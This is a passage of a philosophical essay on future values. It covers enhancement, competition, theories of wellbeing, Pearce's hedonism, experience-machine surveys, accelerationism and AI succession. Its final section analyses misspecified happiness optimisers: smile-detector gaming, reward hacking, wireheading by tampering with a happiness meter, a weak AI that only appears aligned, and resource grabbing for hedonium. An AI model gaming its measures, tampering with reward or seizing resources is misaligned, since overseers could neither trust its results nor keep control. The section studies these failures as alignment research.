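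Buchanan's argument applies to people who choose what to change and can tell the good parts of human nature from the bad. Selection would keep envy and remove friendship, regardless of which is good, if envious workers produced more and friendly ones less. Someone can therefore agree with Buchanan about deliberate improvement and still share Sotala's fear of what the same technology would do under competition.

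Agar accepts moderate enhancement, which takes people to levels within or close to what is currently possible for humans. He rejects radical enhancement, which would take them far beyond those levels, for example to a lifespan much longer than Jeanne Calment's 122 years. His reason is species-relativism, the view that experiences and ways of living properly valued by members of one species may have no value for members of another. He thinks we should judge enhancements by human standards, and that a radically enhanced life would lack much that matters by those standards. For example, he fears that people who did not age would become terrified of accidents and lose their attachment to those they now love.

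Blackford replies that there may not be enough universal human values to support this. Nearly all societies value their own security, love of kin and some concern for outsiders, but people disagree about much else. Human values may also include a wish to escape human limits. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) claims that the desire for new capacities is as old as our species. If he is right, a law that kept people as they are would frustrate part of human nature to protect the rest.

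Species-relativism is also less helpful for judging whether the loss would be bad once it had happened. Our descendants might have no reason by their own standards to regret losing what we value, and we would not be there to regret it. Agar can answer that our standards count now because we are the ones deciding. This is a good reply to someone considering an enhancement for herself, but it is less clear why one generation's tastes should bind a population living a million years later.

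In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom calls human nature "a half-baked beginning" that we can learn to improve. Like Sotala, he thinks humans occupy a small part of a much larger space of possible ways of living, but he thinks other parts may contain extremely valuable ones. Chimpanzees can't understand philosophy or the subtleties of human relationships, and there may be goods that we can't grasp either. On Lewis's theory, some of these goods could already be among our values, because we would want them if we understood them. If so, we could explore that space without giving up what we care about.

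Bostrom wants individuals to decide for themselves which enhancements to use, if any. He also worries that people may neglect things such as meaningful relationships in their "daily struggle for material gain". If that struggle became severe enough, the right to refuse an enhancement might be worth little, like the right to refuse overtime when refusing means losing your job. So his hopes for posthuman life depend on people being able to explore at their own pace, which the singleton he argued for was meant to make possible.

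### Hanson on changing values

Hanson is willing to let competition keep changing what our descendants value. He points out that it has already shaped human values, including those people now want to preserve. In reply to Scott Alexander's fear that competition will destroy everything we care about, Hanson says animals have had brains for at least half a billion years, and he thinks their lives have on average been worth living. He considers a single ruler of the world more dangerous, because it might decay or destroy itself with no competitor to replace it.

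The record may be less informative than Hanson thinks. It is hard to know whether the average animal's life has been worth living, since in many species most of the young die soon after birth. And throughout that half billion years, no animal could copy its adult mind or delete its own desires. Sotala expects technology to remove these constraints, so past competition is weak evidence about what would happen without them.

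Hanson's better argument is about which values we should try to keep. Nobody thinks our descendants must like the same films and clothes as we do. At the other extreme, they could keep only the very general goal of having descendants of their own. Anyone who wants to preserve human values has to choose a level of generality between these, and Hanson sees no obvious reason for everyone to choose the same one. He imagines people who communicate so much by text that they give up speech and mostly lose interest in music, though they still enjoy other arts. He does not find this terrible, and certainly not bad enough to justify handing the world to a powerful AI in the hope of preventing it.

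The music example is a reason to tolerate moderate change, because the people in it still enjoy art and presumably each other's company. But Hanson predicts that, if competition continues, our descendants will value reproduction directly and in the abstract. They would then resemble the creature in Yudkowsky's essay that gives up sweets as soon as they stop helping it to reproduce. Someone who did not mind the loss of music could still object to this, because friendship and every other pleasure would last only as long as they helped produce more descendants.

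## Whether happiness, growth or something else is worth aiming at

Descendants who valued reproduction above all else might not regret giving up friendships and jokes. To judge whether they would be worse off than we are, we need a view of what makes a life go well. The main theories often agree about ordinary human lives, in which pleasure, success and friendship tend to come together. They disagree much more about minds that could be redesigned to have any one of these without the others.

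### What each theory would want

Most philosophers use Derek Parfit's classification of theories of wellbeing, which *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes. Hedonism identifies wellbeing with pleasure, desire theories identify it with getting what one wants, and objective-list theories hold that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. The lists often include knowledge, friendship and achievement, and usually pleasure too, so their defenders mostly agree with hedonists that pleasure is good but think other things are good as well.

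A hedonist with the power to redesign minds would make them feel as good as possible, and would not care what caused the feeling. Jeremy Bentham held that the value of a pleasure depends on how long it lasts and how intense it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this view with a choice between 80 years as a human and life as an oyster, which feels only very faint pleasure but can live as long as you like. If the oyster's pleasure is a millionth as intense as the human's, it matches the human's total after 80 million years, and on Bentham's view any longer oyster life is better. Many people would still choose the human life. The far future might present a similar choice, because the same resources could support a few rich lives or a vast number of faintly pleasant ones.

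John Stuart Mill tried to avoid this conclusion by claiming that some pleasures, such as reading Shakespeare, are of higher quality than any amount of animal pleasure. Critics have long replied that if higher quality makes a pleasure better without making it more pleasant, something besides pleasantness matters, and Mill has given up hedonism. A hedonist can also accept, as some people do, that a long enough oyster life is better.

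Desire theories have a different problem, because a designer can fulfil a desire by changing either the world or the desire. If a woman wants to be a concert pianist, the designer could help her practise for ten years or edit her so that she wants only to own a piano. Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but leaves the user each morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, which is always available. If every fulfilled desire makes a life better, becoming addicted would be a great benefit. Parfit's solution was to count only people's preferences about their lives as a whole, and few people want to spend their lives as addicts. But a designer could edit those preferences too, so a defender of the theory also has to explain why someone's desires before the edit should count for more than her desires after it.

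Under an objective-list theory, a designer can have harmed the pianist even if she is delighted with her new life. But humans wrote the lists, which may not suit other minds. For example, a mind that never felt lonely might lose nothing by having no friends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers think a single account of wellbeing applies to everyone whose life can go well or badly, while some think humans and non-humans need different accounts.

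The table shows roughly what each theory would conclude about three redesigned populations.

| Population | Hedonism | Simple desire theory | Objective-list theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minds in constant bliss that do nothing and want nothing else | Excellent | Excellent | Poor, apart from the pleasure |
| Unfeeling minds that want only to count sand, and do | Worthless | Excellent | Poor |
| Mildly happy friends who make discoveries but badly want to be left alone | Fairly good | Poor | Very good |

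### Pearce's case for happiness

David Pearce's *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) is the best-known plan for making happiness the goal of biotechnology. Pearce predicts that genetic engineering and nanotechnology will abolish suffering in all sentient life over the next thousand years or so. Sadness and anxiety often help our genes spread, even though they are bad for us. He thinks the brain's feedback mechanisms, known as the hedonic treadmill, would leave most people periodically bored or depressed even in the Garden of Eden, so wealth and political reform can't make people lastingly happy unless someone also resets those mechanisms.

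As evidence that mood can rise without better circumstances, Pearce cites the drug iproniazid, which doctors gave to tuberculosis patients in the early 1950s. After a few weeks many became exceptionally happy, although most had not been depressed before, and the effect did not wear off as it does with recreational drugs. This is thin evidence for lifelong bliss, because the patients were also recovering from a dangerous disease. Pearce doubts that this fully explains their mood, but he concedes that most antidepressants do only modestly better than a placebo.

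Pearce has both a practical and an ethical argument for the project. The practical argument is that people already spend much of their lives trying to be happy, usually by indirect methods that fail, so they should welcome one that works. This is persuasive about someone who goes on holiday to cheer herself up, but less so about someone who looks after her sick father, since she presumably wants him to recover and would not be satisfied with a drug that made her stop worrying. The ethical argument is that suffering is bad and happiness good in themselves, and that relieving suffering is more urgent. This argument doesn't depend on what people are trying to achieve, but someone who values other things as well can accept it and still want limits on how we produce happiness.

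Pearce prefers a future of "gradients of bliss", in which people are redesigned so that their feelings still vary with circumstances but never become unpleasant. Suppose ordinary moods range from −10 to 10 and redesigned people's moods range from 70 to 90. A burn might take an ordinary person from 5 to −8 and a redesigned person from 85 to 72. The 13-point drop gives both a reason to move their hands, but only the ordinary person suffers. Many people picture Pearce's future as something like a laboratory rat pressing a lever that stimulates its pleasure centres, for days on end, in preference to food and sleep. Pearce thinks people should be free to choose the human equivalent, though it isn't the future he prefers.

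BLTC's *Superhappiness*, a set of objections and replies on the website that hosts Pearce's book, applies the same idea to boredom. A future person could find a dull task interesting, but less so than one that fascinated her, and that difference would be enough to make her look for something else to do.

The idea fits the earlier point that shifting the whole scale of happiness need not change what anyone chooses. But Rayo and Becker's model also assumed a limit on how much reward a brain can produce. If nobody could go above 10, Pearce's people might have to fit all their feelings between 5 and 10. Someone who could distinguish moods one unit apart would then have about 5 steps instead of 20, and would be worse at telling good plans from bad ones. Pearce therefore needs to raise the limit or make people more sensitive to small differences. BLTC suggests adding receptors for the brain's own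 opioids. Experimental gene therapy has already multiplied the opioid receptors on pain-carrying nerve cells a thousandfold, but relieving arthritis pain is very different from extending the range of human happiness.

Gradients would also help happy people compete. BLTC admits that lever-pressing is not evolutionarily stable, since someone who did nothing else would not raise children or earn a living. Pearce points out that euphoria driven by dopamine, a chemical the brain uses in motivation, tends to make people more active. The danger is mania, in which people lose their critical judgement. BLTC lists avoiding mania among several severe constraints on any such project.

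BLTC also asks whether happiness is like height. Being slightly taller than average is an advantage, but if everyone grew by ten centimetres, nobody would be better off. Some sources of happiness, such as earning more than one's neighbours, work the same way. The feeling itself does not, because curing everyone's toothache would make each person better off without giving anyone an advantage.

For much of this, Pearce needs only BLTC's assumption that if two pieces of music or two friendships are otherwise equal, the more enjoyable one is better. Hardly anyone would deny that, but people disagree about what to do when more enjoyment means losing something else.

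### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick designed a thought experiment in 1974 about whether happiness or something else is worth aiming at, and revised it in 1989. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes the later version, in which a machine can give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you in return. Once inside, you will forget that you chose to enter. Everyone else can use one too, so nobody needs you to stay outside and help. Nozick asks whether you would enter for the rest of your life.

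Most people say they would not plug into Nozick's experience machine, which would give them any experiences they wanted. If only how a life feels from the inside can make it better or worse for the person living it, they seem to be making a mistake. Nozick's followers conclude that contact with reality is itself good for us. This doesn't follow automatically, since people can be wrong about what is valuable. It is more plausible as an explanation of their refusal, because the simplest reason so many people care about reality might be that it matters.

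Desire theorists usually think they can avoid the problem of the experience machine, because someone who wants a real life won't get one inside it. But a few people do want to enter, and a desire theorist has to say that the machine would be good for them. If people could edit their desires in the future, everyone might come to want to enter.

BLTC replies that raising people's usual mood would not put them in a machine. The happiest people today tend to have the fullest social lives, while depression makes people withdraw, so the descendants Pearce envisions might be more engaged with the world than we are. This defends his programme well but hedonism less well, because a consistent hedonist would still have to recommend the machine to anyone who would feel better inside it.

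In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky argues that happiness is not all we want. If he takes ibuprofen for a headache while writing, he does it partly to feel better and partly to finish the piece. So an action can make us happier without happiness being our only reason for it. He also thinks that if happiness were always our only reason, we would be treating other people merely as a means to feeling good ourselves.

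He doesn't go to the other extreme and value things that nobody experiences. He would see no value in a screensaver producing beautiful pictures in a locked room. He thinks a scientific discovery has its full value only if it is real and someone enjoys it. He also cares whether people achieve things by their own efforts, so a future in which a powerful agent secretly arranged everyone's successes would disappoint him even if nobody found out.

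One of his readers objected that happiness must be the final reason for everything we do, because even someone who values science for its own sake must do so because valuing it makes him happy. But this makes the claim true by definition. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade would count as pursuing happiness, and the claim would give us no reason to prefer bliss to anything else.

A better hedonist reply to Nozick is that people may refuse the machine because they care about things other than their own wellbeing. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, for example, think we prefer a real life to an identical simulated one because the real one does some good in the world. Yudkowsky can accept this, since he is asking which future to aim at. If a future full of real discoveries is better than one full of imaginary ones, it doesn't matter much to him whether the difference counts as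 wellbeing.

Nozick's experience machine also combines several features that could occur separately. Joe Carlsmith asks on his blog, Hands and Cities, whether you would be alone inside, how wrong you would be about the simulated world and the real one, and whether you would know where you were. Two uploads who knowingly lived in the same virtual palace could have a real friendship. Nozick's argument is much stronger against a world of people who love mindless simulated companions than against virtual worlds in general.

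### Whether people only prefer the life they know

People may refuse the machine simply because they don't like giving up the life they have. In 1994 Adam Kolber suggested asking whether someone already in the machine would leave. If people refuse to enter because they value reality, they should be willing to leave. In a 2010 study, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had been living in a machine. He told some that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail and others that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. He told a third group nothing about their real lives.

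Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, used a case with no single status quo. A stranger called Boris discovers that he has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, without noticing the switches, and that he had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. He must now settle in one or the other, and will forget having chosen. Participants were asked which would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on everyone else, including his family. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way.

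| Question | Chose the machine | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original (Weijers) | 16% | 84% |
| Leave for prison? (De Brigard) | 87% | 13% |
| Leave for an unknown life? (De Brigard) | 46% | 54% |
| Leave for Monaco? (De Brigard) | 50% | 50% |
| Boris, happier in the machine (Weijers) | 55% | 45% |
| Boris, equally happy (Rowland) | 10% | 90% |

De Brigard concluded that people prefer whatever life they are used to, whether or not it is real. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that only 54 per cent of those who knew nothing about their real lives wanted to return to reality, far fewer than the 84 per cent who refuse to enter Nozick's machine. The version in which people's real lives were in prison is less informative, because only 24 people answered it and a jail is unpleasant whether or not it is real. Leaving would also have meant losing everyone they knew, which another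 critic, Basil Smith, argued made the bias towards the familiar look bigger than it was.

Rowland adds that De Brigard's question doesn't remove the bias, because it makes the machine the status quo. If the bias were equally strong in both directions, and nothing else differed, we could estimate people's unbiased preference by averaging the 16 per cent who would enter with the 46 per cent who would stay. That gives 31 per cent for the machine, still a minority. But the two cases also differ in what they offer, since Nozick's machine offers a wonderful life and De Brigard's unknown life comes with no guarantees. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) also considers aversion to risk, which could make people refuse a machine they had never tried.

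Weijers's 55 per cent for the machine is also hard to interpret, because his question differs from Nozick's in several ways. In a 2011 version, 48 per cent of students (45 of 93) recommended the machine to a stranger who had not divided his life between the machine and reality, and 60 per cent (75 of 124) recommended it to one who had. Removing the single status quo therefore added about 12 points, and notes in the 2013 paper suggest that it added much less when Weijers repeated the comparison. Most of the increase from 16 per cent probably came from something else, such as the fuller description of the machine or the choice being made for someone else. Choosing for a stranger may itself weaken attachment to the status quo, so we can't tell how much of the increase status quo bias explains.

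About a third of those who refused Nozick's machine gave reasons such as the danger that it would malfunction, and others mentioned responsibilities to their families, although Nozick's instructions rule out both. Philosophers seem no better at following the instructions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Guido Löhr found that 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality failed to follow them, compared with 39 per cent of the other people who chose it.

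Rowland thinks many people value both pleasure and reality but give pleasure more weight. Suppose a real life is worth 20 units more than a simulated one with the same amount of pleasure. If Boris can have 100 units of pleasure in the machine and 50 outside, the simulated life is worth 100 and the real one 70. If he can have 80 in either, the simulated life is worth 80 and the real one 100. Someone with these values would choose the machine in Weijers's story and reality in Rowland's without being biased or inconsistent.

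The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist believes. But Rowland asked everyone to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 people who chose reality said it made no difference. A more serious problem is that choosing reality in this version means giving up no pleasure. Someone 99 per cent sure that only pleasure matters would still have a slight reason to choose reality, in case she was wrong. So the 90 per cent shows that most people give reality some weight, but the weight could be tiny.

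Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29 per cent of people would choose the experience machine, but 53 per cent would take a pill that made them feel just as good without affecting how they saw the world. Pearce's idea of resetting people's mood is more like the pill, so a survey about the machine may underestimate how many people would want it.

In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 13 per cent of philosophers said they would enter the experience machine and 77 per cent said they wouldn't. Among the 967 who answered a question about wellbeing, 53 per cent accepted or leaned towards an objective-list theory, 19 per cent a desire theory and 13 per cent hedonism. In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers say that perhaps they should have asked whether it was rational to enter, and that they left the details of the machine to the reader. A hedonist might have answered no because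 they had young children. Still, hedonism is a minority view among philosophers on either question, and the experiments have weakened one argument against it but haven't provided a new one for it.

### What would be left to want

If contact with reality matters, people in the far future will still need something to do in the real world. Bostrom's 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, about what might happen if AI goes well, describes a "post-instrumental" world in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* contrasts this with most earlier utopias, which it calls shallow because they still have problems and just handle them better. A society with free hospitals still needs nurses, for example, but in Bostrom's world machines would nurse, teach and cook better than people, and a drug could keep people fit without exercise.

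People could also change their own minds and bodies however they liked. The Independent quotes Bostrom's worry that they would either be bored or turn themselves into "pleasure blobs", passive minds in a state of artificial contentment. A hedonist wouldn't mind the second outcome, but everyone else needs to know whether a life could still contain anything valuable besides pleasure if machines did all the work.

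Bostrom suggests that, besides pleasure itself, people could have rich experiences of beauty and understanding, and do things for their own sake. They could set themselves artificial goals, as climbers do when they go up Everest on foot even though a helicopter could take them. They could also keep up traditions and relationships that require them personally. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* mentions the "gift of purpose", in which a friend asks you in particular to do something for her. For example, if a grandmother wants her grandson to read to her, a machine can't do it for him, even if it has a better voice.

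Artificial goals, such as those in games, seem less valuable than the ones they would replace. A doctor who discovers a vaccine helps people who have never heard of her, while a golfer's best round matters mainly to him. But few people think disease makes the world better just because it gives doctors a purpose. If machines cured everyone, we would lose some opportunities for achievement and gain better health, which is more important.

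In *Deep Utopia* (2024), a review of Bostrom's book of the same name, Bayesian Investor doubts that we need a purpose. Some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, and he thinks this is a stronger answer than Bostrom's main ones. He also expects his own feelings about purpose to change greatly if he lives for millions of years. This is a good objection to designing the far future around the anxieties of present-day professionals. But if people may stop wanting a purpose, they may also stop wanting friends or the truth, and we would still have to decide which of these changes to welcome.

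Arena Magazine complains that Bostrom never explores how anything other than humans would fare in the world of *Deep Utopia*, and calls it a fantasy that humans with their present biology and desires could rule it. This complaint relates to the problem of competition. Bostrom assumes in the book that things have gone right. If uploads still had to earn their running costs, spending an afternoon on golf would be as much of a disadvantage as he feared in 2004. The book therefore explains what a singleton might protect better than it shows that anyone could protect it.

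### Growth, fitness and intelligence as the goal

Some people think that if competition makes these things so hard to keep, we should value whatever competition produces. On this view, growth, fitness or intelligence is good in itself, so a joyless civilisation that kept expanding would not have failed. Many supporters of growth don't go this far. Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, argued in a 2023 manifesto that growth makes people richer and healthier, which treats growth as a means.

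The British philosopher Nick Land argued in blog posts during the 2010s that intelligence helps an agent get whatever it wants, so an agent that uses its intelligence to become more intelligent will outcompete one that uses it for something else. He therefore rejected the orthogonality thesis. He thought that nature has only ever produced final goals by exaggerating instrumental ones, and that the pursuit of intelligence would eventually displace arbitrary goals such as making paperclips.

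Land may be right about which agents would win, though Shulman's Eudaimonians show that an agent can improve itself for billions of years and still intend to do something else afterwards. But even if every agent with other goals lost, this wouldn't make intelligence the right thing to want, just as misers ending up with most of the money wouldn't make money the only thing worth having.

Effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, appeals to physics instead. Its founders, who include the physicist Guillaume Verdon, claim that the universe favours matter that is good at capturing and using energy. They see life, markets and AI as results of this tendency, and want people to further it by using more and more energy. They do not insist that the beings who use the energy should be human.

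Even if physics has such a tendency, it doesn't follow that we should promote it. Bodies tend to decay, but that gives doctors no reason to help them decay. If the tendency will prevail whatever we do, our support is unnecessary, and if it depends on our choices, we still need a reason to choose it.

Bostrom's example of a plague that kills all mammals is a problem for anyone who thinks fitness is good in itself, because the germs would have won by the only standard that fitness provides. A follower of Land could reply that germs are stupid and intelligence is what matters. But suppose the plague is a swarm of tiny machines that is cleverer than all of humanity, feels nothing, and uses its intelligence only to make more of itself. It is hard to see why the swarm's victory would be better than the germs', except that it might later produce something we care about. Intelligence seems valuable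 mainly for what it discovers and for the minds that enjoy the discoveries.

We can test growth the same way. Suppose one galaxy contains nothing conscious but uses a thousand times as much energy as another, which is full of happy people with friends and interesting work. Someone who values growth for its own sake should prefer the first. Most people who admire growth would probably prefer the second, which suggests they admire it for what it has usually brought.

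Arguments for "worthy successors" are harder to dismiss. The writer Daniel Faggella uses the term for a posthuman intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that we would gladly let it determine the future instead of humanity. He thinks it should be conscious and keep developing new powers and values. The unfeeling swarm would fail this test. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, also argued in 2023 that people should prepare for succession by AI instead of resisting it.

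A hedonist could welcome such a successor if it felt more happiness than we do, and an objective-list theorist could if it understood more and loved better. But then it would be worthy because of its happiness, knowledge or love, so the proposal doesn't provide a new goal to replace them. It also requires us to recognise consciousness in a machine, which nobody knows how to do. If Bostrom is right that people are not disposable, even a wonderful successor would not make up for the deaths of the people it replaced. A successor that left them alive and well would avoid that objection.

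### Whether the origin of happiness counts against it

Supporters of growth might reply that happiness is no better as a goal, because it evolved only as a way to get animals to reproduce. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay compared happiness to the pancreas, which has a function whether or not we assign it one, and thought that seeking happiness for its own sake was usually destructive. Another replied that the historical function of happiness is clear, but the meaning we give it is an entirely separate question.

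The complaint may be that a signal is useful only for what it indicates. A driver who is low on fuel gains nothing by pushing the needle on the gauge to "full". But pleasure, unlike the needle's position, feels good. It also indicated reproductive success, which most people don't want to maximise, so someone who enjoys a pleasure that doesn't help them reproduce is not making the driver's mistake.

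We lose something if our feelings no longer track what we care about, as when a rat that can press a lever to stimulate its brain's reward system neglects its food. This is a strong objection to constant bliss, but not to David Pearce's gradients of bliss, because feelings that still vary with circumstances carry information.

Another objection is that we can't trust our belief that happiness is good, because evolution gave it to us. A belief with such an origin could still be true, but we would have no more reason to trust it than a compass that points towards a nearby magnet wherever north is. In 2006 the philosopher Sharon Street argued that evolution has influenced our values in much this way. Our ancestors left more descendants if they valued their children and avoided injury, whether or not there was any independent truth about what was valuable. If such a truth exists, our evolved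 values would match it only by a remarkable coincidence.

Hedonists reply that pleasure and pain are a special case, because we seem to learn that agony is bad just by feeling it, whereas we may need intuition to tell us that loyalty is good. This is one of the best arguments for hedonism because, if it works, the evolutionary origins of our beliefs would undermine every other value but not pleasure. However, all we learn for certain from feeling agony is what it is like and that we want it to stop. The further belief that it is bad, whoever feels it and whatever anyone thinks, could still come from evolution.

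The argument applies at least as much to the alternatives. Friendship, curiosity and an interest in the truth also spread because they were useful, so someone who rejects happiness because it evolved should also reject most of what objective-list theorists value and most of the desires that desire theorists want to fulfil.

Growth and fitness are no easier to defend as goals than happiness. People who admired strength and sided with winners probably had more surviving children, and they would have done so even if winning had no value. Land's reasoning about competition may not rely on these feelings, but it supports only a prediction about which agents will prevail. To conclude that their victory would be good, he also needs a value judgement, which is open to the same doubt because it would come from an evolved brain.

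Street thought that things can matter, but that what is valuable depends on what we value rather than on an independent truth that our ancestors happened to discover. On that view, people who still care about happiness after learning where that concern came from have as good a reason to pursue it as they ever had. The same is true of friendship and knowledge, and even of growth for anyone who would still want it if nobody were there to enjoy it.

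## What happens when an optimiser is told to maximise happiness

Suppose people choose happiness as their goal and build a machine powerful enough to bring about a great deal of it. Before they can give the machine this goal, somebody has to define happiness in terms it can use to compare how much happiness different outcomes contain.

### Smiles

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that simple machines learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build this learned recognition into much more intelligent machines as their innate values. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence with those values might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces.

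*Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006) argues that it is contradictory to imagine an AI clever enough to control a galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face. Yudkowsky answered in *Magical Categories* that the AI could tell them apart and still count both as smiles. Suppose the designers label training photos of smiles "yes" and photos of frowns, cats and boats "no". A rule that accepts only human smiles fits these labels, but so does a rule that also accepts smiley faces, so the AI can't learn from the photos alone which is right. We reject the second rule because we know why we wanted smiles, and that reason isn't in any of the photos.

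Yudkowsky's argument is stronger than Hibbard's. A clever machine could work out what its designers meant, but it would do what they meant only if it already had that goal. Hibbard is right that smiley faces are easy to rule out, since the designers could add some to the photos labelled "no", but they would still have to think of every other case in advance.

Even a perfect smile detector would fail once the AI could produce smiles using fewer resources than it takes to please people. Suppose it has 1,000,000 units of resources and three possible methods.

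| Method | Cost per smile | Smiles it can afford | Does anyone feel happier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve someone's day | 100 | 10,000 | Yes |
| Fix someone's face in a permanent smile | 1 | 1,000,000 | No |
| Build a tiny smiling mannequin | 0.01 | 100,000,000 | No |

A weak AI can use only the first method, so it produces smiles only by improving someone's day. An AI that can use all three will build mannequins, and if the detector excludes mannequins, it will manipulate people's faces instead. In a 2003 exchange with Hibbard, Yudkowsky pointed out that the measure would appear to work while the AI was too weak to replace people, or predicted that it would lose if it tried. Years of good behaviour by a weak AI would therefore be little evidence of how a strong one would behave.

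Hibbard said he had moved beyond built-in recognition of expressions and that critics should address his newer ideas. In 2004 he suggested that people's agreement should help define happiness. Yudkowsky thought this would only lead the AI to mass-produce things that resembled programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!"

### Reports and reward signals

People's reports of their feelings are probably better evidence of happiness than their facial expressions, but an optimiser could raise the ratings they give in several ways. If a woman rates her happiness 6 out of 10, it could raise her rating to 10 by giving her a wonderful year. It could also get a 10 by threatening her, or by making her forget every better day so that she rates an ordinary one as the best she has known.

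Two reasonable measures can disagree even without tampering. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) discusses a study in which Ren and colleagues looked for "functional pleasure and pain" in 42 language models, leaving open whether the models feel anything. They compared each model's reports about interactions with its later rankings of pairs of interactions. The average correlation was 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the measures agreed better in more capable models.

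A correlation of 0.47 is useful for research but poor for optimisation. Suppose the rankings were right and rose linearly with the reports. If an optimiser picked interactions 4 standard deviations above average on the reports, they would be only about 1.9 above average on the rankings (0.47 × 4). Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes the pattern in ordinary interactions also holds in extreme ones. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) proposes three tests for deciding when a model has such a state. Tests like these may work well when nobody is trying to pass them, but an optimiser that gained from high scores would have a reason to build models that passed.

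Defining happiness by what happens in the brain may not solve the problem. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, describe research in which pleasure is a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to a sensation. A machine told to maximise this gloss could add as much as possible to one experience that is easy to provide, such as lying motionless on the ground. If the designers instead defined pleasure as anything that functions as a reward signal, the machine could build trillions of tiny minds and set each one's signal to the highest possible number.

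These two results are bad for different reasons. If the brain research is right, the people on the ground feel intense pleasure, so a hedonist might not object. The tiny minds may feel nothing, because a reward signal is not pleasure. In that case, even a hedonist would agree that the machine had failed.

### Wireheading

In people, wireheading means stimulating one's own brain, but in a machine it means tampering with whatever measures its success. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats this as a special case of reward hacking, which is any exploitation of a badly specified reward. A teacher whose pay depends on exam marks hacks the reward if he teaches only the questions that come up every year, and wireheads if he breaks into the office and changes the marks. A less predictable exam would prevent the first, but preventing the second requires keeping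 the marks secure.

Whether a machine would tamper with a measure of happiness depends on what its goal refers to. Suppose a meter shows the total happiness of a town, which is now 1,000. The machine could raise real happiness to 1,200 by building parks, or leave the town as it is and set the meter to 999,999. It will change the meter if its goal is a high reading, but if its goal is the town's happiness, it will build the parks, because it will predict that changing the meter would leave happiness at 1,000. In that case, it might also guard the meter against tampering by other people.

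Muehlhauser and Helm are concerned mainly with machines of the second kind, whose goals are about the world. They think a machine that wanted only reward might hijack its own reward signal and never become superintelligent, because it would not model itself and so could not protect or improve its hardware. If they are right, that is some reassurance about reward-seeking machines, but one that did understand its own hardware would have a reason to take resources from everyone else to keep its reward high. Designers who want the second kind of machine still have to define "the happiness of the town" without relying on smiles, answers or signals.

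### Why a perfect measure leads to hedonium

Designers must choose a theory of pleasure before they can build a machine that measures happiness perfectly. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), language agents probably have no sensory pleasure if pleasure is a special felt quality. But most philosophers of wellbeing think sensory pleasure depends on one's attitude to an experience, which makes it easier for machines to qualify as having it. Two machines that measured happiness perfectly under these different theories could therefore give opposite results for the same computers.

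Whichever theory the designers choose, a machine told to produce as much happiness as possible has to find which things produce the most from a given amount of energy. A human body uses much of its 100 watts for digestion, movement and keeping warm. Suppose a happy person produces 1 unit of happiness a day, and a tiny digital mind produces only a hundredth of a unit but runs on a ten-thousandth of a watt. The power that keeps one person alive could run a million of these minds, which together would produce 10,000 units a day, so the machine would choose the tiny minds.

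On his blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), Carl Shulman gave the name "hedonium" to computing hardware optimised to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy. EA Forum's *Hedonium* notes that some people call it utilitronium, though that word can also cover other things a utilitarian might value, such as satisfied preferences. Muehlhauser and Helm imagine a genie that follows instructions exactly. If told to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, all repeating the most pleasurable experience possible. According to LessWrong, some people would welcome this outcome, while others take it as proof that we value more than happiness.

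The argument for hedonium assumes not only hedonism but also that the machine adds up happiness across all minds. A machine told to maximise average happiness might prefer one ecstatic mind to a trillion happy ones, and a machine told to make the people now alive as happy as possible would have to keep us, though perhaps immobile. The argument also assumes that a very simple mind can feel intense pleasure, and that the trillionth identical copy adds as much value as the first. Many people would deny that each copy adds as much value, because they don't think a trillion copies of the same book would make a library a trillion times better. But a hedonist can reply that a headache is just as bad if someone else has exactly the same one.

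Hedonium need not consist of tiny minds. Suppose a mind with running cost c has happiness c^a. A budget B can run B/c such minds, so total happiness is

B × c^(a − 1)

If a mind's happiness grows more slowly than the resources it uses, the machine should build the smallest minds it can, and if happiness grows faster, it should put everything into one giant mind. For example, if a mind that uses four times the resources is only twice as happy, four small minds are better than one large one, but if it is eight times as happy, the large one is better. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) conclude in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that it would be something of a coincidence if human-sized minds turned out to be the best.

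Shulman also defined "dolorium", hardware optimised to produce pain. He argued that pleasure and pain should be equally energy-efficient to produce. Knutsson objects that this leaves out the resources needed to design and make the hardware, and that hardware for pain may be easier to make. If he is right, people trying to cause suffering on a vast scale would have an advantage over people trying to cause bliss. An error that reversed the sign of the machine's goal would be far worse than one that made it pursue paperclips.

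### Why a happiness maximiser takes resources too

A machine built to maximise happiness has the same reason to acquire energy and matter as one built to maximise paperclips. Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019) describes a supposed duty to send out self-copying probes at close to the speed of light. The probes would convert our galaxy and then its neighbours into blissful matter, until the expansion of the universe put the rest out of reach. To someone on a planet in their path, these probes would seem little different from the resource maximisers that competition might produce.

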